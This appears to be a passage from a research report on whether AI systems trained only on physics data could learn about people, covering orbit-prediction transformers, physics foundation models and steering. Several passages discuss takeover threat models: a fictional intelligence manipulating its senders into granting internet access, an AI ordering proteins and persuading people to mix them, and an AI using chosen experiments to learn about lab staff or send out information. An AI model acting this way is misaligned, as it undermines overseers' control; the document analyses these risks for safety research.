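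These errors matter less when people can also run experiments. Researchers who want a material with a certain property can use a rough calculation to discard most of several thousand candidates, apply a better method to the rest and then make the few that remain. A physics-only system could therefore be very useful even if its predictions were imperfect, including to someone who wanted the material for a harmful purpose.

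A system can also skip the calculation and learn from examples. In 2000 Laughlin and Pines called it "patently absurd" to predict what proteins do from the basic equation. AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but it learned from structures that experimenters had measured. Its success therefore doesn't contradict Laughlin and Pines, though it does show that a system can predict results it could never have derived.

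Two contributors to a safety forum disagreed about how much could be worked out about water from the laws alone. One thought that a highly educated person who knew only the current theory of particles, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure. The other replied that a computer with unlimited power could calculate the right freezing point from that theory, and that real approximations are more principled than sceptics assume. For example, the standard method for decades gave band gaps that physicists knew were too small, but they didn't adjust it just to make the answers match. Both contributors could be right, since the first was describing a person and the second an unlimited computer. A real physics-only system would fall between the two, probably closer to the person.

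### A question that no algorithm can settle

Some questions about matter could not be answered even with unlimited time and memory. A material's spectral gap is the difference in energy between its lowest possible state and the next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample grows, and gapless if a continuous range of energies begins immediately above the lowest one. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no algorithm can determine, for every material, whether it is gapped or gapless from a description of how its particles interact.

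The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Cubitt and colleagues designed a family of imaginary materials, one for each whole number *n*. Each is a flat grid of identical particles that interact only with their neighbours. The lowest-energy state of material *n* contains a record of every step a general-purpose computer takes when it runs on input *n*.

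The particles also form a pattern of squares in ever larger sizes. Each square holds its own copy of the computation, and larger squares have room for more steps. Every copy that stops adds a little energy, and these additions accumulate across the grid. The material therefore has a gap if the program stops and is gapless if it never does. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a material has a gap would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

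The theorem applies to samples that grow without limit. A finite grid has a finite list of energies, which a computer could in principle calculate. But the theorem undermines the common shortcut of simulating larger and larger samples and assuming that the trend will continue. Some of these imaginary materials look gapless as the sample grows until, at a certain size, a gap suddenly appears. No algorithm can work out that size for every material in the family.

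Cubitt and colleagues called their models highly artificial and did not know whether small changes would destroy the effect. In a later version with a single line of particles, small changes do destroy it. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) slightly raised the energy of one of the states a particle can take. Particles in that state divide the line into segments, and a long segment lowers the energy by only a minute amount. Even a very small increase per segment outweighs this reduction, so programs that run for a long time before stopping no longer affect the gap, and a finite calculation can settle whether there is one. It is unclear whether anything similar would work for the flat grids, because their pattern of squares is much more rigid.

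The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a capable AI system would be unable to work out how real matter behaves, since engineers work with finite samples and can measure them. The theorem also doesn't make physics different from mathematics, because the halting problem is itself mathematical and limits a mathematics-only system just as much.

### From matter to people

A large system can still be predictable. *Big data* describes an ordinary quantity of matter with around 6 × 10²³ particles, each of which needs six numbers to give its position and velocity. Statistical mechanics, which deals with the average behaviour of many particles, can often describe such systems with far fewer variables. For example, anyone who knows the temperature, volume and amount of a thin gas can calculate its pressure, because the pressure does not depend on which molecule is where.

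Averages are much less useful for predicting what a person will say, which can depend on a single memory. The computational physicist offered a deliberately simple model of a brain as 100 billion switches, each on or off. Even with 99 per cent of the settings known, the remaining billion switches could be set in 2^1,000,000,000 ways. People can predict one another with much simpler models, but they learn those models by observing people.

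Even if a physics-only system found an equally good shortcut, it would still lack information about the frozen accidents that Hartle described, which no approximation can supply. It might conclude from the laws that intelligent life is possible, and perhaps guess some traits that evolution tends to produce, without learning anything specific about its overseers.

### Three frames of a falling apple

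Observations can supply what the laws leave out, and Yudkowsky thought people greatly underestimate how much a powerful intelligence could learn from them. In his story *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), humanity has an average IQ of 140, and one day stars across the sky begin to change brightness, one per second. After about seven weeks they have transmitted 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows. Researchers spend years studying the grid, and one group thinks it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space.

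Ten years later a second grid arrives and fits this theory, with some of the objects slightly moved. Physicists propose laws for the motion. The third grid shows how the motion is changing and forces a major revision. By the fifth, the message looks almost exactly as they expect.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He meant that it would be actively considering the theory as a hypothesis, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". The third frame matters because it shows whether the apple is speeding up, whereas two frames show only how far it has moved.

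He accepted that there are limits. An observer cannot expect one bit of data to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Repeating a message adds no information, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thought nothing in the story came close to these limits.

Yudkowsky's standard for the ideal learner was Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computer program that could have produced the data and weights each by its length, with every extra bit roughly halving the weight. No real machine can carry it out, partly because some programs run forever without producing the data and no algorithm can identify them all (the halting problem).

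One defender of the claim guessed that a program for general relativity or quantum theory would take less than a kilobyte, while a few images could supply a couple of megabytes. Hutter's estimate for the known laws is longer, at 20,000 bytes, but the images would still contain about a hundred times as much data. If every bit were relevant, a few frames would be more than enough to work out the laws.

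### Why the apple is not enough

Most of those bits are not about the laws of physics. In a detailed 2023 rebuttal, the computational physicist, who uses the name titotal, points out that a 400-megapixel camera reveals no more than a toy one if the room is dark and the lens cap is on. A system could learn a lot from the first few frames of a falling apple, including that there are objects, that they are three-dimensional and that they accelerate as they fall, but the twenty-first frame would add very little.

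The main difficulty is underdetermination, which means that several theories fit the same evidence. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but a video of two apples shows them falling at the same rate without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against the theory.

The attraction between the apples is far too weak to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, the calculation is as follows:

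- The force is *Gm²/r²* = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.01 / 0.25, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.
- Each apple's acceleration is this force divided by 0.1 kilograms, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared.
- In ten seconds each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres, roughly the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms.

The post gives an acceleration about ten times too small, apparently because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would meet after about 1.2 days, not the five days it states. The correction doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Three frames from an ordinary webcam cover less than a tenth of a second, and in that time each apple would move less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

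The video shows the effect of the Earth's pull but not its source. The apples might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view. The video also does not show how the force changes with distance. The Earth's gravity varies by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop, so an inverse-cube law would fit the video too.

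A blade of grass doesn't help either, because its shape depends on its mass, its density and the structure of its cells, none of which a webcam can measure. titotal also revealed that the two example pictures in the post were computer graphics made without simulating Newton's or Einstein's gravity, so anyone who had deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

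Physicists get around these problems by isolating one variable at a time. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory in the 1790s, using lead balls of around 160 kilograms and a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out air currents. The evidence for general relativity came from similarly specific observations. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds (just over a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. No amount of intelligence could extract this kind of evidence from the webcam's frames unless the webcam happened to record it.

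### Considering a theory and establishing it

Yudkowsky and titotal were partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity. In the rebuttal, titotal argues against the stronger claim that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability and Einstein's a reasonably high one. Titotal acknowledges the weaker reading but considers it uninteresting, on the grounds that what matters is whether the superintelligence could use its knowledge to achieve anything.

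Suppose a system watching a video of a falling object initially considers a constant downward pull 1,000 times as probable as general relativity. Both theories predict the same first three frames to within the camera's accuracy, so after the third frame the ratio is still 1,000 to 1. Three million more frames of the same kind would not change it. To establish either theory over the other, the system needs an observation for which their predictions differ.

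Some commenters objected that the simpler-looking theory might not start with such an advantage. One argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory for a mind thoroughly familiar with curved geometry. titotal replied that general relativity was the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including the constant speed of light, but not of three pictures. The same commenter also distinguished theories that are short to write down from those that are quick to compute. General relativity does much better by the first standard, which Solomonoff induction uses.

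The accelerating spaceship also supports Yudkowsky's case a little. Einstein reached general relativity partly by noticing that a person in a closed room could not tell gravity from steady acceleration. A system that saw different objects fall at the same rate might well have the same idea, so it is plausible that it would consider general relativity.

Another commenter argued that idealised induction must describe both the laws and how they lead to these particular pixels, with a camera, a planet and apples, which takes much more information than the laws alone. Since the method minimises the total length of the explanation, it might choose the wrong laws if they made the rest shorter. The defender thought the extra information might still fit into a few megabytes and guessed that a gigabyte of more varied video could be enough. Nobody in the discussion had a way to test these estimates.

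### Could a few observations reveal people?

Developers of a physics-only system would normally give it the laws, so whether it could discover them from an apple matters less than whether it could discover people. In Yudkowsky's story, the message eventually reveals its senders. The senders start teaching the sign for "rock", and humanity concludes they are not very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved and plan how to manipulate them. A million years later, the senders explain how to reply, and humanity persuades them to give humans access to their internet.

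Yudkowsky's story is fiction, so he could decide how much the clues would reveal. But in the story, the grids of moving objects reveal a great deal about physics and much less about whoever sent them. The senders lose control by communicating, first by teaching and then by accepting replies.

The limits that Yudkowsky accepted also apply here. A bit of data reveals something about people only if it is correlated with them. In another post, the computational physicist imagined an AI trying to guess a password, the name of someone's first cat. The conversation it had seen contained almost no relevant information, so extra intelligence would hardly help. Measurements of colliding particles contain even less information about the cat. A commenter suggested that a system could infer from the structure of its images that its designers probably live in three-dimensional space, but knowing that would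 not help it deceive them.

Underdetermination also gives some protection, since many kinds of builder could have produced the same physical data. But titotal's argument depended on having only a few frames of a single scene, whereas a useful physics-only system would need large amounts of varied data, including the results of experiments that isolate one variable at a time. From such data it could establish the laws of physics without learning much about people, because good experiments also exclude the experimenter's influence. Cavendish watched his apparatus through a telescope from outside the room so that his presence would not disturb the air. The notes that accompany a measurement could reveal more about people, so developers would have to remove them.

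A mathematics-only system has no measurements, so it could infer things about the world only from the problems people give it or from the machine it runs on.

The physicist's later post also examined one of Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios, in which an AI orders proteins from laboratories and persuades someone to mix them, and the result builds molecular machines. The physicist guessed that persuading people would be the easy part. Designing machines that work on the first attempt would probably require experiments, which take time and give people a chance to notice. Persuasion would be much harder for a physics-only system than for a general language model, because the physics-only system has no model of people, and its knowledge of physics would not remove the need for experiments in designing the machines.

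If developers let the system choose its own experiments, it could isolate variables for itself, and some of those might concern how people behave. For example, it could make the same request in two different ways and see which one the laboratory staff carried out, which would give it evidence about the staff as well as about physics.

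## Experiments on models trained only on physical data

Researchers have trained several neural networks only on data from simulated physical systems. The data consists of quantities such as positions, pressures and temperatures, with no text, so these networks come close to being physics-only systems. They are far weaker than the superintelligence Yudkowsky imagined, but researchers can test what they have learned.

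### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

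The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote out the positions at intervals of a week or six months. This produced 20 billion tokens, the units that language models read. A token is usually a piece of a word, but here it stood for one of 7,000 strips of space, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

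The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen. R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. Planets move smoothly, so a rule that predicts no change from the last position does fairly well over a short interval. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's for one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller for 100 steps ahead.

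The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means training it a little further on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already represented masses and distances should need only a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1 per cent of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

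They repeated the test with 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to match a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of the model's predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force was the cosine of a cosine and depended on only one of the masses, and another took the sine of a sum that included the distance and the number 8,569.2. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions all five times.

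One possible objection is that a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so nobody could calculate the force on it from its positions alone. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test orbit in the training data. Only the distance changes along an orbit, so those two values should have been enough to work out the rest. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which noticeably affect each other's motion. Its force predictions again implied a false law, in which the force shrinks exponentially with distance.

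### How the inductive bias probe works

A model might fail to predict forces because of some difficulty with that one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit the examples it has seen. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should prefer rules that depend on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies.

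A simple example is a model that reads lists of moves along a line. "Right, right, left" and "right" end at the same place. If the model keeps track of position, it should treat these two lists alike when it learns any new task that depends only on position. It should usually treat lists that end at different places differently.

For orbits, the probe worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose the state that they wanted to test for, which was the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
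2. They created 100 small datasets. Each paired 100 points from different orbits with numbers calculated from the state by a simple formula, and the formula varied between datasets.
3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. They collected every copy's predictions for the same set of other orbits.
5. They measured how similar the predictions were for pairs of points, and whether points with similar states received similar predictions.
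6. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly.

The transformer did badly. It often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it relied on rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks.

The same thing happened with the board game Othello, which involves no physics. A transformer trained on millions of games chose legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time, but its score for treating identical boards alike was only 0.70 out of 1, about the same as an untrained network's. It seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next, which is enough to predict legal moves. Its training was still useful. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, the transformer was right 96 per cent of the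 time, compared with 75 per cent for one that had not been trained on the game. A model can therefore score poorly on the probe and still have learned something about the state.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were presumably trained on text about Newton's law. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of those positions. The prompt called these values "outcomes" and did not mention force. The models had to fill in the missing values, and mostly did so poorly. This suggests that a model trained on text about a law can still fail to apply it when not told that it is relevant. But the test involved only five solar systems, and language models have improved a great deal since 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

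### How a shorter memory produced a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to the 7,000 strips of space. The model represents each strip by a list of 768 numbers, which are random before training. Two neighbouring strips therefore start out as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system, and the model has to learn from the data which strips are close together.

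It had only partly done so. Liu and colleagues used linear probing, which looks for a weighted sum of each strip's numbers that gives the strip's true position. The best match had an R² of about 0.86. When they used it to plot the points of a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. A model with such a distorted map can hardly calculate the distances it needs to work out gravity.

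Using fewer, wider strips helped. In a simpler test with points moving back and forth along a line, the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of strips doubled. But wide strips make predictions less precise, so Liu and colleagues tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors grew until planets fell into the star or flew away, because the network used each prediction as input for the next. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than the best version that used strips.

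Even so, the network did not represent forces precisely until the researchers also shortened its memory. In Newtonian mechanics, the next position of a planet is approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends its path. A network given only two positions must compute the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, linear probing recovered the force from its internal values with an R² of about 0.999. The R² fell to about 0.9 when the network was given 100 positions.

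The network with the longer memory instead learned, in effect, to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along the curve, which was closer to Kepler's approach than to Newton's. Its internal values gave the length, width and orientation of each planet's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the network with a two-step memory.

### Why the ellipse fitter predicted better

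The ellipse fitter was also more accurate over long periods, which Liu and colleagues attributed to its better resistance to noise. As a rough illustration, positions in their simulations were 0.2 time units apart. If each position has a small independent error of size *e*, a velocity calculated from two consecutive positions is wrong by roughly √2*e*/0.2, or 7*e* per time unit. After 50 steps, that error alone would put a planet moving in a straight line about 70*e* from its true position. Fitting a curve to dozens of positions lets many of the errors cancel. An ellipse is also a closed curve, so a planet that follows it can't gradually drift away.

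A developer who chose the most accurate predictor would therefore have chosen the network that represented force less precisely. That network's method works as long as each planet orbits one star undisturbed. If a spacecraft fired its engine, or a second star passed by, the old positions would not lie on the new path. A network that calculates forces might still predict the path by adding the new force to the old one. Liu and colleagues expected networks of this kind to handle unfamiliar situations much better, but they did not test this.

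Their result also depends on a simplification: every planet orbited the same star, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. A network with a two-step memory could not have predicted those orbits accurately, because two positions are not enough to work out how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. Linear probing also shows only that the network contains information about force, not that the network uses it to make predictions.

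The underdetermination that titotal found in videos of falling apples can also affect orbits. In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026) gave the example of an object moving in a circle, where gravity can produce the same motion as a spring-like force that grows with distance. No recording of that motion would show which law was responsible. Releasing the object from rest at twice the distance would settle the question, because the spring-like force would then pull eight times as hard as gravity. More generally, Yuan and Liu proved that, under certain mathematical assumptions, an observer can recover a law to any desired accuracy only if some available experiment distinguishes it from every alternative.

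This does not explain the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. Most of their orbits were ellipses, and a spring-like force would put the star at the centre of each ellipse instead of off to one side, where gravity puts it. These orbits were evidence against a spring-like force, but the model could do well at its task without learning the correct law.

Other experiments have separated accuracy from physical understanding. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reported networks that approximated the motion of objects while violating the conservation of energy. Energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much in their generated trajectories as in the true ones. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) found that a network designed to conserve energy made stable long-term predictions but could not predict what would happen under a changed law.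 A network with a different design could predict the effect of reversing a force, even though its training data included no such reversal, but its long-term predictions still drifted.

Accuracy is not a reliable guide to what a physics-only system has learned. A very accurate system may not have learned the law that produced its data, but a modest change to its design may be enough for it to represent the forces involved.

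### Models that predict many kinds of flow

A physics foundation model is a neural network trained on data from many physical systems to predict how each system changes over time. Most work with fields, which are quantities that have a value at every point in space, such as the temperature or pressure shown on a weather map.

In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2026) trained GPhyT (General Physics Transformer) on 1.8 terabytes of simulations. These included fluids flowing around obstacles, shock waves, gas passing heated rods and water pushing air out of porous material. The model receives four successive snapshots, each a grid of 256 by 128 points with values for pressure, density, temperature and velocity. It estimates how fast each value is changing, and a standard numerical method calculates the next snapshot from these rates. If the temperature at one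 point is 20 degrees and rising by half a degree per step, the next value is 20.5. The model can use the new snapshot to predict the one after it.

GPhyT's input does not specify which equations apply. The researchers also varied the time between snapshots and rescaled each dataset separately, so that the model would have to infer the speed and scale of what was happening from the snapshots. They compared this inference to how a language model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt.

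On familiar kinds of systems, GPhyT's typical error in predicting the next snapshot was about a seventh that of DPOT, the best competing model. The other competitors included MPP, Poseidon and a UNet, a general-purpose image network that did better than both MPP and Poseidon. Over 24 steps, GPhyT's advantage mostly disappeared, and Poseidon eventually did slightly better than GPhyT.

Wiesner and colleagues also tested GPhyT on two kinds of systems it had not been trained on, supersonic flow around an obstacle and a turbulent layer between hot and cold gas. Its errors were much larger than on familiar systems, but smaller than those of the other models. The researchers wrote that none of the models made highly accurate long-term predictions, let alone replaced numerical solvers, the conventional programs that calculate flows from the equations. GPhyT handles only two dimensions, and its training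 covered only fluids and heat.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPhyT and four other models more systematically, on eight kinds of physical systems. The researchers varied the complexity of the starting conditions and the time between snapshots. When the snapshots were further apart or closer together than any in training, errors rose to as much as seven or eight times their usual level. In 37.5 per cent of the combinations of model and system, models first trained on other physics did worse than models trained from scratch. Larger versions did worse than the smallest one in a quarter of cases. Chu and colleagues called the models "conditional rather than universal generalists".

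These models work well mainly in conditions similar to those in their training data, so they are much less general than a physical law.

### Steering a simulation from inside the model

Walrus, another physics foundation model, comes from the research collaboration Polymathic AI. Like GPhyT, it takes a few snapshots, predicts the next change and adds it to the latest snapshot. Its training data came from the Well, a 15-terabyte collection of 16 kinds of simulations, including simulations of supernovae, sound waves and chemical reactions.

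In *Physics Steering* (2025), Fear, McCabe and colleagues looked for physical concepts inside Walrus with a method that other researchers had developed for language models. They ran Walrus on simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other, some with vortices and some with smooth flow. For each group, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They then subtracted the smooth-flow average from the vortex average to get a "vortex direction" that they could add to the model's activations during later simulations.

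Adding this direction during a simulation of smooth flow produced vortices, and subtracting it from a swirling flow made the vortices disappear. The first result was more convincing. Walrus predicts changes, so subtracting the direction might simply have stopped it from predicting any, but that could not explain how vortices appeared in a smooth flow. The researchers also found a direction for diffusion, which blurred the boundary between fluids, and one for speed, which made vortices form earlier.

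Some directions also worked on other physical systems. The vortex direction strengthened convection in a fluid heated from below and produced more rotation in colliding gases, especially along shock fronts, where real vortices tend to form. The speed direction made the shock fronts move faster. The vortex direction also turned small moving spots in a simulated chemical reaction into spirals, even though the simulation had no flowing fluid. Fear and colleagues suggested that Walrus might use the same abstract representation of rotation for unrelated systems.

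Fear and colleagues were less sure whether the steered simulations were physically possible. Some versions of the vortex direction increased convection whether the researchers added or subtracted them. Flows that were far from forming vortices naturally needed a strong push, which made their pressure and velocity fields unrealistic. The researchers also did not report steering the model with random directions, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to vortices. The chemical system can form spirals without steering, so a less specific disturbance might produce them too.

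If the method proves reliable, it could help overseers tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, which Garrabrant hoped they might one day be able to do. The experiment at least found physical concepts that people can recognise in a system with no language. But the researchers chose vortices partly because they are easy to see, and people must decide in advance which concept to look for and supply examples with and without it.

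### From simulations to a laboratory

A model trained only on simulations might have learned the simplifications in the programs that produced them instead of how the real world behaves. In *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026) tested Walrus on a case where simulations and experiments have disagreed for decades.

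When a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one, fingers of each push into the other and eventually create a turbulent layer where they mix. Physicists call this Rayleigh–Taylor instability. Once the turbulence has developed, the thickness *h* of the layer grows roughly as

h = αAgt²,

where *t* is time, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *A* is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. Most experiments find that the growth coefficient α is about 0.06 or 0.07, but idealised simulations usually give between 0.02 and 0.03. Real mixing layers therefore become two or three times as thick in the same time. The leading explanation is that experiments start with larger ripples between the fluids than the simulations do.

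The researchers trained a version of Walrus without any examples of this instability. It failed when they applied it directly, so they fine-tuned it on three detailed simulations and tested it on another. It then reproduced the main features of the flow, including an α of about 0.02. Three other widely used types of network failed on the same task. Fine-tuning on one simulation was enough for Walrus to capture the large-scale structure.

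For the laboratory test, the researchers fine-tuned Walrus on two-dimensional slices from one of the simulations. They then gave it the first two frames of real experiments, in which the fluids are separated by a sliding barrier that is then removed. The model had seen no experimental data in training. Its early predictions were poor, partly because none of its training simulations included the removal of a barrier. But later in each run, α rose into the experimental range, near 0.07. The same model produced about 0.02 when it started from simulated frames, so the difference must have come from the starting frames. Without fine-tuning on the instability, Walrus produced unstable predictions from the experimental frames.

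Another test used fluids whose density was layered in a way that resists mixing, which the model had not seen during fine-tuning. The model correctly predicted that mixing would slow down but underestimated by how much.

The laboratory result is encouraging but narrow. The team had slices from only six experiments, used three of them for its main comparison, and claimed success only for late growth, not for the details of each flow. People who built Walrus took part in the steering and turbulence studies, and Chu and colleagues did not include Walrus in their benchmark. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledged that they do not know how Walrus represents the flow.

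The experiment illustrates Wigner's division between laws and initial conditions. The fine-tuned model had learned a rule for how the fluids change, and the first frames supplied the particular facts about the laboratory. Together, these let a model trained entirely on imaginary fluids make a roughly correct prediction about real ones.

Romain Watteaux, one of the paper's authors, works at the military applications division of France's atomic energy commission, the CEA. He helped provide the simulations, and the CEA also funded Stefan Nixon's doctoral research. Rayleigh–Taylor instability occurs in many settings, including supernovae, oceans and fusion experiments that compress small amounts of fuel. Watteaux's affiliation does not show that anyone has used Walrus to design weapons or intends to.

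### No people, no self and no goals

None of these models has any evident knowledge of people. GPhyT receives only grids of physical quantities, so a person could appear in its data only as an obstacle in the flow. Its developers kept other information about people out of the data by choosing simulations of fluids and heat. Choosing physics as the subject would not have been enough, because measurements of a building's temperature or electricity use are also physical data, and a model trained on them could learn when people wake up, go to work and come home.

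Even the turbulence study contained a faint trace of human activity. After the main test, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned Walrus on two of the laboratory experiments, and its predictions of the early flow improved considerably. Walrus had learned something about the disturbance caused by removing the barrier. This shows how information about people's equipment and actions can enter a physics-only system through measurements, although this particular information would not help it deceive anyone.

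The models also have no evident representation of themselves. Nothing in the descriptions of their training data suggests that it included computers, although the physics of gas flowing past heated rods is relevant to computer cooling. A developer could easily add simulations of computer chips, but these alone would not give the models self-location.

The models' lack of goals has more to do with their training, which adjusted them only to make their predictions more accurate. They also do not choose actions. As with the predictive language models that Fornasiere and colleagues discussed, the software around a model could supply a goal. For example, an engineer could connect GPhyT to a program that tries thousands of obstacle shapes and keeps the one that mixes two fluids fastest.

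In this respect, the training method matters more than the subject. Developers can train a theorem prover by rewarding it for each proof it completes, which encourages it to search for ways to reach a goal. A mathematics-only system trained this way would have less information about the world than Walrus but behave more like an agent.

The experiments on orbits and games also suggest that the models' limited understanding is not caused by physics itself. Vafa and colleagues found similar weaknesses in models trained on Othello, and Liu and colleagues obtained a much better representation of force by changing a network's design but not its subject. Developers are also trying to broaden the training data. Wiesner and colleagues want to extend GPhyT to three dimensions and add mechanics, chemistry, molecular dynamics and optics, which would make it more useful and give it much broader knowledge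 of the physical world.

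## Experiments on AI systems that try to discover physical laws

The models described so far only predict what a physical system will do. Researchers have also tested AI systems that try to discover physical laws by proposing explanations and choosing experiments to test them. Nearly all of these systems are general language models, so their results don't directly show what a physics-only system could do. However, the results show that discovering physical laws, unlike mathematics, requires observing or interacting with the world.

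### Proofs and measurements

A computer can check a proof without any outside information, and once it has confirmed every step, the question is settled. Experiments can't settle claims about nature as conclusively. For example, gravity is thought to make all objects fall at the same rate, whatever their material. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Newton confirmed this with pendulums to about one part in a thousand, Laplace later reached one part in ten million, and Eötvös one part in a billion. Each test left less room for a difference, but no measurement can show that the difference is exactly zero.

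A system that does new physics needs measurements. Sometimes old ones are enough, as when Kepler worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's records. In that case, the system only receives information. But existing records often fit several theories equally well, and then someone has to run a new experiment. If the system chooses the experiment, it also sends information out.

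It is easy to underestimate how much information a system can send out through its experiments. If it sets ten dials on an apparatus, each with 1,000 positions, each choice of settings carries about 100 bits (10 × log₂ 1,000), so a hundred experiments carry about 10,000 bits. Yudkowsky's provability oracle could send out only one bit. People could inspect the settings before each experiment, but this would slow the work down, and *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes laboratories that combine AI-designed experiments with robots and automated analysis in order to save time.

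### Physics in Lean

Physicists can still use proof checkers for the mathematical part of their work. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes Physlib, a shared library of physics written in Lean, the language of the Riemann hypothesis proof. It covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum theory and string theory. Writing physics in Lean has already exposed mistakes. For example, it showed that a stability condition for a theory with two Higgs fields, given in a widely cited 2006 paper, misses some borderline cases.

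Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate the method with a very small theorem. They define a particle as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and they define its kinetic energy as ½*mv*². Lean then confirms that the kinetic energy is never negative, because the mass is positive and a square cannot be negative. But a fourth power cannot be negative either, so if someone had typed ½*mv*⁴ by mistake, Lean would still accept the proof as valid, even though the physics would be wrong.

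Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its premises. A person has to judge whether the formal definitions match the intended physics, and only observations can show whether the premises hold for a real system. Mathematicians also have to judge whether a formal definition matches the concept they had in mind, but they don't have to test their premises against observations.

Physicists also routinely use theories that contradict one another, such as Newton's gravity for bridges and Einstein's for satellites. If someone added both to Lean as axioms, Lean could prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore recommend stating physical assumptions as conditions of each theorem, so that a checked result has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows".

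AI systems already write formal physics proofs well, partly because Lean can immediately check whether a proof works. They are less reliable at choosing definitions, for which no automatic test exists. They also write formal physics much faster than people can read it, so a large library may contain valid proofs about definitions that nobody has checked.

Keeping track of units can catch errors such as adding a length to a time, and *Lean4Physics* (2025) set out a system of physical units in Lean. But a false law can have consistent units. For example, the units still balance in a law where gravity weakens with the cube of distance, as long as its constant has different units from Newton's.

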